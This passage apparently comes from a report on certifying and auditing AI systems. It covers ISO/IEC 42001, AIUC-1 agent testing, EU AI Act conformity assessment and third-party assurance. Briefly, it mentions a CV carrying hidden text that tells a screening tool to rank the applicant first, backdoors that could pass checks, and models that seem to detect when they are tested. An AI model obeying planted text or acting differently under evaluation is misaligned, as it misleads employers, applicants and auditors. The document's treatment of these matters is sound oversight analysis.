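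ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for certifiers. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) describes it as an addition to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The new standard is meant to ensure that auditors are competent to assess organisations that develop or use AI, including their data quality, risk and transparency. Accreditation bodies can use it to decide which certifiers to recognise.

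ISO/IEC 42006 came out more than a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, so the certifiers of Amazon and Anthropic did their first audits without it. Those certificates can still be good, but buyers should pay more attention to the later surveillance audits. They should also check that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, because unaccredited firms can also sell certificates.

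### A worked example: the impact assessment

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the company that sells the triage model from the earlier examples must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. This requirement appears in the standard's main clauses as well as its annex, so the company cannot avoid it by excluding an annex control.

The auditor would ask for the written procedure, then choose the triage model and ask for its latest assessment. She would check who wrote and approved the assessment, whether it covered patients who need an interpreter, and whether the company added the findings to its list of risks. She would also check that the company repeated the assessment when it last significantly changed the model.

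Certifiers divide failures into minor and major nonconformities. If the company had assessed nine systems on time and a tenth two months late, the auditor would probably record a minor nonconformity. The company could get its certificate once the certifier accepted a plan to fix the problem. If the company had a good procedure but had never applied it to the triage model, the failure would probably be major, because the model affects patients' safety. The certifier would then have to verify the correction before issuing a certificate.

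Now suppose the assessment is complete and honest, and shows the same miss rates as the hospital's test, 12 per cent for patients who need an interpreter and 5 per cent for the others. The directors have accepted these rates for now and plan to collect more data. The company passes, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum miss rate. If the company had set itself a limit of 8 per cent and ignored the result, the auditor could record a nonconformity. A looser limit would have avoided the nonconformity, as with NIST's framework.

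The audit may still have done some good. The company might never have compared the two groups without a management system, and the clause on improvement requires it to act on failures it recognises. But a hospital that wants to know the miss rate should ask for the test results, because the certificate won't contain them.

### CEDAR-42001: grading the practices behind a pass

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to learn more from the same audit for AI that controls physical equipment, such as robots and vehicles. The method splits the seven clauses into 159 requirements. For each one, the assessor first records whether the company conforms, as in an ordinary audit.

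The assessor then scores the practice behind that verdict from 0 to 4 on five qualities:

- **Traceability:** records link decisions and changes to the requirement.
- **Operationalisation:** staff carry out the practice consistently.
- **Monitoring:** someone checks whether it works.
- **Improvement:** the company changes the practice when it finds faults.
- **Integration:** the practice fits with related parts of the system.

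Fixed rules convert the scores into one of five maturity levels and compare that level with a target. The target rises with the harm a failure could cause, so a robot's emergency stop must reach a higher level than its battery reporting. A company can therefore conform to a requirement and still fall short of the target.

Surve and colleagues tried the method on Meridian Robotics, a fictional company whose records they wrote themselves. Meridian had well-tested emergency stops, but nobody monitored how its AI models performed in service. It had also left the robots' communication network out of the scope, even though it carried stop commands. Its statement of applicability listed some controls as implemented without any evidence that they were operating.

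Meridian conformed to 143 of the 159 requirements, or 90 per cent. Only 49 of those 143 practices (34 per cent) earned a high grade for monitoring, improvement and integration. Under four other grading rules, the share ranged from 22 to 46 per cent.

Meridian is fictional, so these figures don't show how common such gaps are in real companies. It had seven major nonconformities, so it would not have received a certificate yet. But if it had corrected all seven, it could have been certified without changing the other 94 practices, and a customer who saw only the certificate would not have known about them.

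The grades still depend on documents and judgement. Surve and colleagues use a low grade to mean that the evidence for a control is weak, not that the control doesn't work. They did not test whether different assessors would give the same scores. Huang and colleagues found disagreements over much simpler maturity scores, which suggests that assessors would often disagree here too.

The method is more useful for deciding where to send engineers. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after another car had thrown a pedestrian into its path, then pulled over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Surve and colleagues rated both the manoeuvre and the company's communication about the accident as major nonconformities. The first calls for work on the control software and the second for changes in management, a difference the conformity verdict alone does not show. Surve and colleagues already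 knew what had gone wrong, so their analysis does not show that the method would have revealed the danger beforehand.

### AIUC-1: a certificate for an agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. It sells certification for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. AIUC described its certification process in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess an agent's controls. AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate after reviewing both sets of results.

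| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The management of AI within a chosen scope | A chosen agent |
| Main evidence | Documents, records and interviews | Evidence of controls, and attacks on the agent |
| Who accredits the auditors | Independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certifier | AIUC |
| How long it lasts | Three years | One year |
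| Checks in between | Yearly surveillance audits | Tests every three months |

The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The quarterly tests cover harmful answers, answers outside the agent's purpose, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools, and resistance to attacks such as prompt injection.

AIUC gives the example of an agent issuing an unauthorised refund. The supplier would show the auditor which tools the agent may use, the limits on its transactions and the logs of its actions. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. This process resembles the permission checks that suit ETSI's standard, and provides much better evidence than a written policy on refunds.

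AIUC-1 is weaker on tampering. Its controls for verifying models with checksums or signatures, and for signing production software and models, are optional. A supplier could therefore earn the certificate without any technical means of detecting that someone had swapped its model.

ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was the first company to earn the certificate. Other holders include Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, and Cursor. Alpharun, which makes AI for sales coaching, also holds it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun*.

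Few results have been published. Limebear, an ElevenLabs employee, writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. He says that the process produces pass and fail rates but does not give them. If the tests were spread evenly, there would be about 417 per category. Even if the agents had passed them all, this would support only a failure rate below about 0.7 per cent in each category, assuming that the tests were independent and resembled real use. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, points out that many of AIUC's scenarios are variations on the same attack, so the evidence is probably weaker than this.

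Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Limebear reports that businesses building on ElevenLabs's platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified an agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. Reusing the platform's controls is sensible because it avoids auditing the same servers repeatedly. But most of the new scrutiny should go to the agent's instructions, data and tools, which are the customer's own.

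Quarterly tests fit fast-changing products much better than yearly audits. But a supplier that replaces its model the day after a test could run the new one for three months before AIUC tests it. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap by requiring suppliers to test significant changes themselves before release. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens to a certificate when an agent fails a quarterly test, so a buyer should ask about this before relying on a certificate.

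The supplier also decides which agent to submit. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not show that a bank has configured the product safely.

### Who pays, and who wants a seal

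Companies seeking certification usually choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor known for failing clients may lose business to a more lenient one. AIUC-1 adds to this pressure because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and profits from the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance.

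If a certifier rejects few applicants, its certificate can be worse than uninformative, because dubious businesses may be over-represented among those it certifies. Economists call this adverse selection. It can happen because a dubious business may need a seal much more than one that already has a good reputation.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman found this pattern among websites with privacy seals from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He checked more than 500,000 popular sites against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which checked websites automatically. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. In the academic version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, the difference remained when he looked only at complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat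 stricter requirements, did better.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe also measured different things. TRUSTe certified that a site followed its privacy policy, and a site could do that and still send its users spam. This partly excuses TRUSTe, but it wouldn't help a user who took the seal to mean that the site was safe. Buyers can misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

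TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that TRUSTe screened applicants, but not that it rejected the right ones. If it turned away 120 of 1,000 applicants and 5.4 per cent of the other 880 were untrustworthy, it would still have certified about 48 untrustworthy sites. Edelman (2006) blamed the incentives, since certifiers earned a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

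Privacy seals from 2006 are only indirect evidence about AI certificates. A full ISO/IEC 42001 audit takes more effort than a website seal, which should put off some weak companies. Which companies choose to apply also matters less when large customers demand a certificate from every supplier, because good and bad companies then both have to apply. But many of them will then want the certificate as quickly and cheaply as possible.

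### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that automated compliance work, of selling fake audits. Most of the evidence concerned SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over customer data. Business customers often ask software suppliers for these reports.

DeepDelver used a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the auditors' conclusions had been written in advance, and some customers had paid only $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typo.

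Similar wording alone would prove little, because auditors use templates. Conclusions written before the audit would be far more serious, because the reports would then provide no evidence about the companies they described. Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said in a statement on 4 April that it had been silent because of ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve, and customers' reliance on the reports led to a class action. The accusations remain allegations unless a court or regulator confirms them.

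Delve's case is a warning about certificates that rest mainly on documents, though it does not involve ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. Software can now produce convincing policies and records in minutes, so auditors can guard against this by choosing samples themselves, speaking to the staff concerned and watching a control operate on the live system.

### Accreditation, surveillance and insurance

Accreditation deters ISO certifiers from issuing empty certificates, because a certifier that does so risks losing its accreditation and most of its business. However, accreditation bodies observe only a small share of audits. AIUC also checks its auditors. The audit firm Sensiba announced that it had provisional accreditation and would get full accreditation only after a witness audit, in which the accreditor observes the auditor's work. But AIUC benefits when more companies get certified, so its supervision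 is less independent than that of an outside accreditation body.

Surveillance audits help catch companies that prepare carefully for the first audit and then let their practices lapse. They work less well when a company knows roughly when the auditors will come and prepares again each year. Quarterly tests of the agent are harder to pass with paperwork.

AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist argue that insurance gives certifiers a reason to be strict. An insurer that certified dangerous agents would have to pay for the damage, whereas an ordinary auditor would keep its fee. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written with Trout, who was a consultant to AIUC, they recall how Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance rewarded safer building in Philadelphia. Kvist also told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not carmakers, carry out crash tests.

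This argument is much stronger for an insurer that pays its own claims than for AIUC. Mindgard cites media reports that a partner insurer pays the claims while AIUC earns commission, possibly with a bonus when losses are low. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 and AIUC's commission is 15 per cent. AIUC would earn $15,000 from the sale, and its partner would pay if the customer claimed $1 million. AIUC could lose any bonus and eventually the partnership, so it has some reason to be careful, but much less than if it had to pay the $1 million itself.

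Insurance also works only for losses that someone notices and claims, which leaves out most hidden backdoors. A customer who receives a wrongful refund won't report it. For more ordinary failures, claims could eventually provide better evidence than any count of tests. AIUC and its partners could publish how often certified agents lead to claims, compared with similar uncertified agents. They would have to match the agents by use and value at risk, because careful suppliers may be more likely to take part, as with Cyber Essentials.

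## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certification is voluntary, but from December 2027 the European Union's AI Act will require companies to assess certain AI systems against legal requirements before selling them in the EU. Most companies may do the assessment themselves, even for systems that help decide who gets a job. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that usually need one anyway. By late 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to explain how to comply had taken legal effect.

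### Requirements in law, details in standards

The EU has regulated many products the same way since the 1980s. A law sets essential requirements for what a product must achieve, and European standards organisations supply the technical detail. The law on toys, for example, requires that small children cannot choke on them, and a standard describes a test cylinder that loose parts must not fit inside.

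When the European Commission lists such a standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. Authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise. Companies may comply in another way but must show that their method is adequate.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies this method to AI. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ETSI's EN 304 223 covers some of the same ground but gives no presumption of conformity, because the Commission has not listed it.

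### High-risk systems and the new dates

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law governing that product requires an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

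The provider, which is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. It cannot exempt a system that profiles people.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed to wait until standards and guidance were available, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that legislators chose fixed dates. The rules will therefore apply even if the standards are late again.

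A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early, and perhaps to put off improvements that would count as significant changes.

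### Two routes to the CE mark

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes two conformity assessment procedures. Under internal control, the provider checks its own system. Under the other, a notified body (an independent assessor designated by a national authority) examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

| Type of system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
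|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control or a notified body if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | Sometimes |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | Internal control | Never |
| AI in products under 11 EU laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices | The procedure in the product law, extended to the AI requirements | Usually |

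The hospital triage model in the earlier examples falls under Annex III and probably also under medical device law. The Omnibus gives product law precedence in such cases, so a notified body would normally examine the model. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants can do the assessment without an outside body.

A notified body can examine an AI system much more closely than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can. It can inspect the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's tests are inadequate and, as a last resort, demand access to the trained model. Its certificate is valid for up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a regulated product.

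However, the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the same pressure as in private certification. The provider does not choose in two cases. A public authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities. The Commission's AI Office often supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission picks the notified body, although the provider still pays.

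### A worked example: ranking job applicants

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The tool's vendor is the provider, and the retailer is the deployer. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is in Annex III, and the vendor cannot claim the exemption because ranking applicants involves profiling them.

The vendor starts with risk management under Article 9, which requires it to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the tool may learn from past hiring decisions to rank older applicants lower. The vendor must set its metrics and thresholds before it tests for this.

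Article 10, on data governance, requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and examined for bias. To find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, the vendor may need applicants' ethnicity data, which data protection law normally makes hard to use. The Omnibus allows the vendor to use such data if no other data would do, provided that the vendor protects it and deletes it afterwards.

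The technical documentation (Article 11) describes the tool's purpose, design, data, tests and known limits. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The vendor must also build in logging, write instructions for the retailer, and design the tool so that a recruiter can understand and override a ranking.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Vendors have to declare their tools' accuracy in the instructions, but the Act does not specify a minimum. Suppose that experienced recruiters judged 400 past applicants suitable and one vendor's tool shortlists 340 of them, or 85 per cent. A competitor whose tool shortlists 70 per cent could also pass its own assessment if the competitor considered that level appropriate for the tool's purpose.

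To test robustness, the vendor could run the same CV through the tool in several layouts and check whether the CV's rank changes. If the tool keeps learning from the retailer's decisions, the vendor must also limit feedback loops, in which the tool's earlier rankings influence the data it learns from.

The cybersecurity part of Article 15 is one of the few binding rules anywhere that mention data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. It also covers inputs designed to fool a model, such as a CV with hidden text that tells a screening tool to rank the applicant first. The Act requires measures against these attacks "where appropriate", but it does not require proof that the attacks will fail. A vendor that records its data sources, verifies signatures on model files and tests for hidden text has a good case that it complies, though a well-made backdoor could get past all three.

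Internal control has three steps. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and it checks that its development process and monitoring plan match the documents. If it is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark in digital form and registers the tool in an EU database.

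When a provider assesses its own system, the result is what ISO calls a first-party declaration, not a certification. A buyer can tell from the CE marking whether a notified body took part, because that body's identification number follows the marking if it did. Anyone can read the declaration and the instructions for use in the EU database, but the technical documentation, which contains the evidence, goes only to authorities that ask for it.

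After the sale, the vendor must collect data on how the tool performs and correct faults. The vendor normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which leaves vendors three months to use them before the rules apply.

### When the system changes

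A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. According to CERRE, the Commission's guide to EU product rules allows companies to reuse earlier test results in the new assessment for anything the change does not affect.

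CERRE uses the retailer's tool to show how hard the definition can be to apply. It treats the first case below as probably substantial and leaves the others open. The right-hand column gives a reasonable reading of each case.

| Change | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, adds performance reviews and analyses applicants' videos | Almost certainly: the purpose, data and functions are all new |
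| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Probably, if the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Not if the vendor planned this and the results stay within set limits |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and cut-off in the vendor's settings | Not within a range the vendor tested; possibly outside it |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Depends on what the vendor planned and tested |

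In the first case, the retailer would become the provider and have to carry out the assessment. The vendor would have to give the retailer documentation, information about known faults, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such changes. Many retailers would find this difficult, and some may not realise that they have become providers.

The last case is the most common problem for modern AI. Suppose the vendor built its tool on another company's language model, and that company releases a new version every few months. Article 43 exempts planned changes to systems that "continue to learn" after sale, but a replacement model has not learned anything from use. The vendor could rely on the definition and argue that it planned the replacement. That argument is harder to make because, under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, the provider should have assessed learning-related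 changes in advance, which is impossible for a model that does not exist yet.

A sensible compromise would be to set the tests for a new version in advance, as the federal agency could with its résumé model. The vendor could specify in its documentation that a new version must shortlist at least 82 per cent of the 400 suitable applicants, keep differences between groups within a stated limit, and pass the hidden-text tests. A version that met these conditions would count as a planned change, and any other version would need a new assessment. A vague statement that "we may update the model" should not count as a plan.

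For this to work, the vendor needs notice of each update, but CERRE finds that the Act largely omits how companies should tell one another about changes. The Omnibus helps a little by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it, with possible fines for both. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include notice of updates. A small vendor may have trouble getting such terms from a large model developer. The general-purpose model does not go through conformity assessment, because Article 43 covers only high-risk systems.

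Small changes can also add up. If each monthly update lowered the share of suitable applicants shortlisted by half a percentage point, the rate would fall from 85 to 79 per cent in a year, even though no single update looked important. CERRE suggests a periodic review of accumulated changes. Providers could get much of the same benefit by comparing each new version with the one they originally assessed rather than with the previous one.

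Changing one AI system can also affect others that rely on its output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. A properly planned update that improves the first system may give the second a range of scores it was never tested on. The Act assesses each system separately, so neither provider might notice. The hospital is best placed to test the two together, but it may not have the expertise.

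CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Its report had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, although CERRE says the companies are not responsible for its contents. The concern is reasonable for systems that need a notified body, but weaker for the applicant-ranking tool, because the vendor would only have to repeat part of its own assessment, and a careful vendor would run most of those tests anyway.

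### Late standards and scarce assessors

The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. Standards committees work by consensus among companies, governments and other groups, which is slow even for familiar products. For the AI Act, the committees also had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, and there is no test for discrimination as simple as the cylinder used to check toys for small parts.

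The first standard to take legal effect was EN 18286 on quality management (prEN 18286 in draft). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal status on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It mainly supports Article 17, which deals with how a provider organises its work. Standards for most of the technical requirements in Articles 9 to 15 are still missing, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration.

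European officials judged ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for the quality management system required by Article 17. The standard lets a company choose its own goals and scope, whereas Article 17 requires a system that keeps every high-risk product in line with the law, with procedures for managing modifications, reporting incidents and dealing with authorities. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

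The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in mid-2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*, 2026). Some providers will also have the option of using the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. An AI system that meets those rules can also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The first standard for that Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

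EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by early September 2027 for them to have legal effect when the Annex III rules begin, and providers would then have almost no time to apply them. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

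The delay affects biometric systems most. Without harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission, their providers cannot use internal control and must find a notified body. The Omnibus acknowledges that countries have been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for conformity assessment. As a stopgap, it lets many notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, but this does not cover biometric systems outside those products. These notified bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

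The Commission lists designated bodies in a public database called NANDO. Each designation covers only certain kinds of system, so the number of bodies listed is a poor measure of capacity. The Omnibus has 14 codes for products and biometric uses and eight for technologies, including one for generative AI. A body qualified to assess emotion recognition in video may not be qualified to assess an AI agent.

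### Should companies assess themselves?

Self-assessment is normal in EU product law, and there are good reasons to use it for AI. The provider knows its system best and can start testing during design, when faults are cheapest to fix. Outside assessors are scarce, and the Pentagon had to suspend its own programme partly because it had too few. Notified bodies would also have little to assess systems against until the standards are ready, so requiring providers to use these bodies before then might mainly cause delays and inconsistent verdicts.

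An outside assessor does not guarantee safety. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The auditors examined the company's procedures and records, and PIP hid the silicone from them.

Authorities can still demand documentation from a provider that assesses itself, order it to withdraw the system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

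These penalties deter only if someone discovers the fault. The owner of a toaster that catches fire knows it is faulty, but bias that is obvious in an AI vendor's data may be invisible to each person it harms. An applicant whom the ranking tool wrongly rejects can learn that the employer used AI and may ask for an explanation, but she cannot see how the tool ranked thousands of others. Self-assessment is therefore weakest for much of Annex III, where the Act relies on it most.

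The vendor also has an interest in the outcome of each decision it makes, including which risks are acceptable, what accuracy is appropriate and whether an update is substantial. Honest companies can rate themselves too generously, as the Pentagon found when contractors reported their own security scores, and the AI Act's requirements leave far more room for judgement than a question about passwords.

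The Act allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas of Annex III, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough assessors. The Commission will need more evidence than complaints for that decision, because complaints alone would miss hidden failures.

Authorities could check a random sample of registered systems each year, requesting the documentation and repeating the main tests. If they picked 5 per cent of systems, a company with ten would have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one check in any year. This would need far fewer assessors than examining every system before sale. It would also show how often repeat tests confirm providers' own results, and in which areas the Commission should first require third-party assessment.

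## Independent audits of AI systems and their developers

An independent audit is an examination of an AI system, or of its developer, by people who work for neither the developer nor its customers. Most such audits are voluntary. Even the EU's AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and developers that invite auditors in usually decide what they may see. The best-documented examples are the reviews that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, has done of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but twice found its evidence for this inadequate. More testing would help less than one might expect, because ruling out rare failures takes tens of thousands of tests and some models now show signs of detecting when they are being tested.

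### An assurance process for a single system

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a standard process for outside assessors, with five design requirements. The process should examine both how an organisation built a system and the results. It should cover the system's whole lifecycle and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, and lead to concrete recommendations. It should also come with evidence that it is usable and effective, which about two-thirds of existing tools for responsible AI lack.

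Kim and colleagues call this "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually after deployment. Most other writers on AI use "audit" for both.

The assessor starts by finding the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and those whom the system affects. She interviews them from a prepared list of questions and collects data, code, models and documents. She then rates eight stages of the system's life:

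- **Value proposition:** whether AI would improve on current practice.
- **Problem formulation:** how the team turned a business need into a technical task.
- **Data collection** and **data processing:** which data the team chose and how it prepared them.
- **Statistical modelling:** which model the team chose and how it fitted the model to the data.
- **Testing and validation:** whether the model performs well enough to use.
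- **Deployment** and **monitoring:** how the model fits into real decisions, and who watches it afterwards.

Each stage has subcategories, and each subcategory gets separate ratings for process and outcome on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. For organisational feasibility, a subcategory of the value proposition stage, a team is lagging on process if it never considered how staff do the task today. The system is lagging on outcome if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect. The two ratings can differ, because a team may study a hospital's triage desk for months and still build something the nurses cannot use.

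Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One was a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, for which they interviewed four people. The other was a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, for which they interviewed seven, including three end-users. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance for their opinions.

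The interviews showed that the firm had built its tagging tool largely because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, and there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who disliked it, and the firm never deployed it. An assessment at the first stage could have saved most of that work. In the housing project, an end-user wanted to know how the model was affecting people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the project, and some staff struggled to remember early decisions.

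This is modest evidence for the process. The interviews mostly brought out what somebody in the organisation already knew, which is useful to an outsider but different from finding a hidden fault. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, the performance results or the documentation, so the trial left the outcome ratings largely untested. They also used the interviews about the tagging tool to design the ratings, so the housing system is the fairer test. The six experts judged the process after a ten-minute presentation, and three expected errors from causes such as inconsistent judgements between assessors. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sells assurance services, helped fund the research.

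One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Internal teams know the business better than outsiders do, and companies have little incentive to give outsiders access.

### The weakest stage or the average

The assessor finishes by giving the whole system one of four grades:

1. The assessor had too little access to judge.
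2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. It meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The first grade is a good idea because it lets an assessor who saw too little say so without passing or failing anyone. Which of the other grades a system gets depends heavily on how the assessor combines the stages. "Basic" marks the baseline, so a strict assessor would give the second grade to any system with a lagging stage.

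Suppose two companies sell triage models. With lagging counted as 1 and industry-leading as 4, their ratings are as follows.

| | Monitoring | Each of the other seven stages | Average | Grade if the weakest stage decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 1 | 4 | 3.6 | Below baseline |
| Supplier B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Meets baseline |

Averaging puts A far ahead, but the strict rule puts B ahead. The strict rule has some merit, because if nobody watches A's model in use, it could miss more and more urgent cases for months, and good initial design would not help those patients. The strict rule also gives A a strong reason to improve its monitoring. Under that rule, raising monitoring to basic would lift A above the baseline, while A's average would rise only from 3.6 to 3.75.

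However, the strict rule magnifies assessors' mistakes. If an assessor wrongly rates a stage as lagging 5 per cent of the time, a sound system with eight stages has a 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of failing by mistake. Under averaging, one such mistake would lower the result by less than 0.4. An assessor who uses the strict rule should therefore get a second opinion on every lagging rating before issuing a grade.

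### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies for frontier developers, defined as those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would check each company's claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry practice. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Testing a single product would miss much of this, since a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

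Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly particular systems | Much of the information the company supplies | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
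| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | So little that the company could not hide anything important | Not yet feasible |

A higher AAL, like a higher Common Criteria level, means more confidence in the audit's findings. It doesn't mean the company is safer, and an AAL-2 audit could conclude that a developer's security is very poor.

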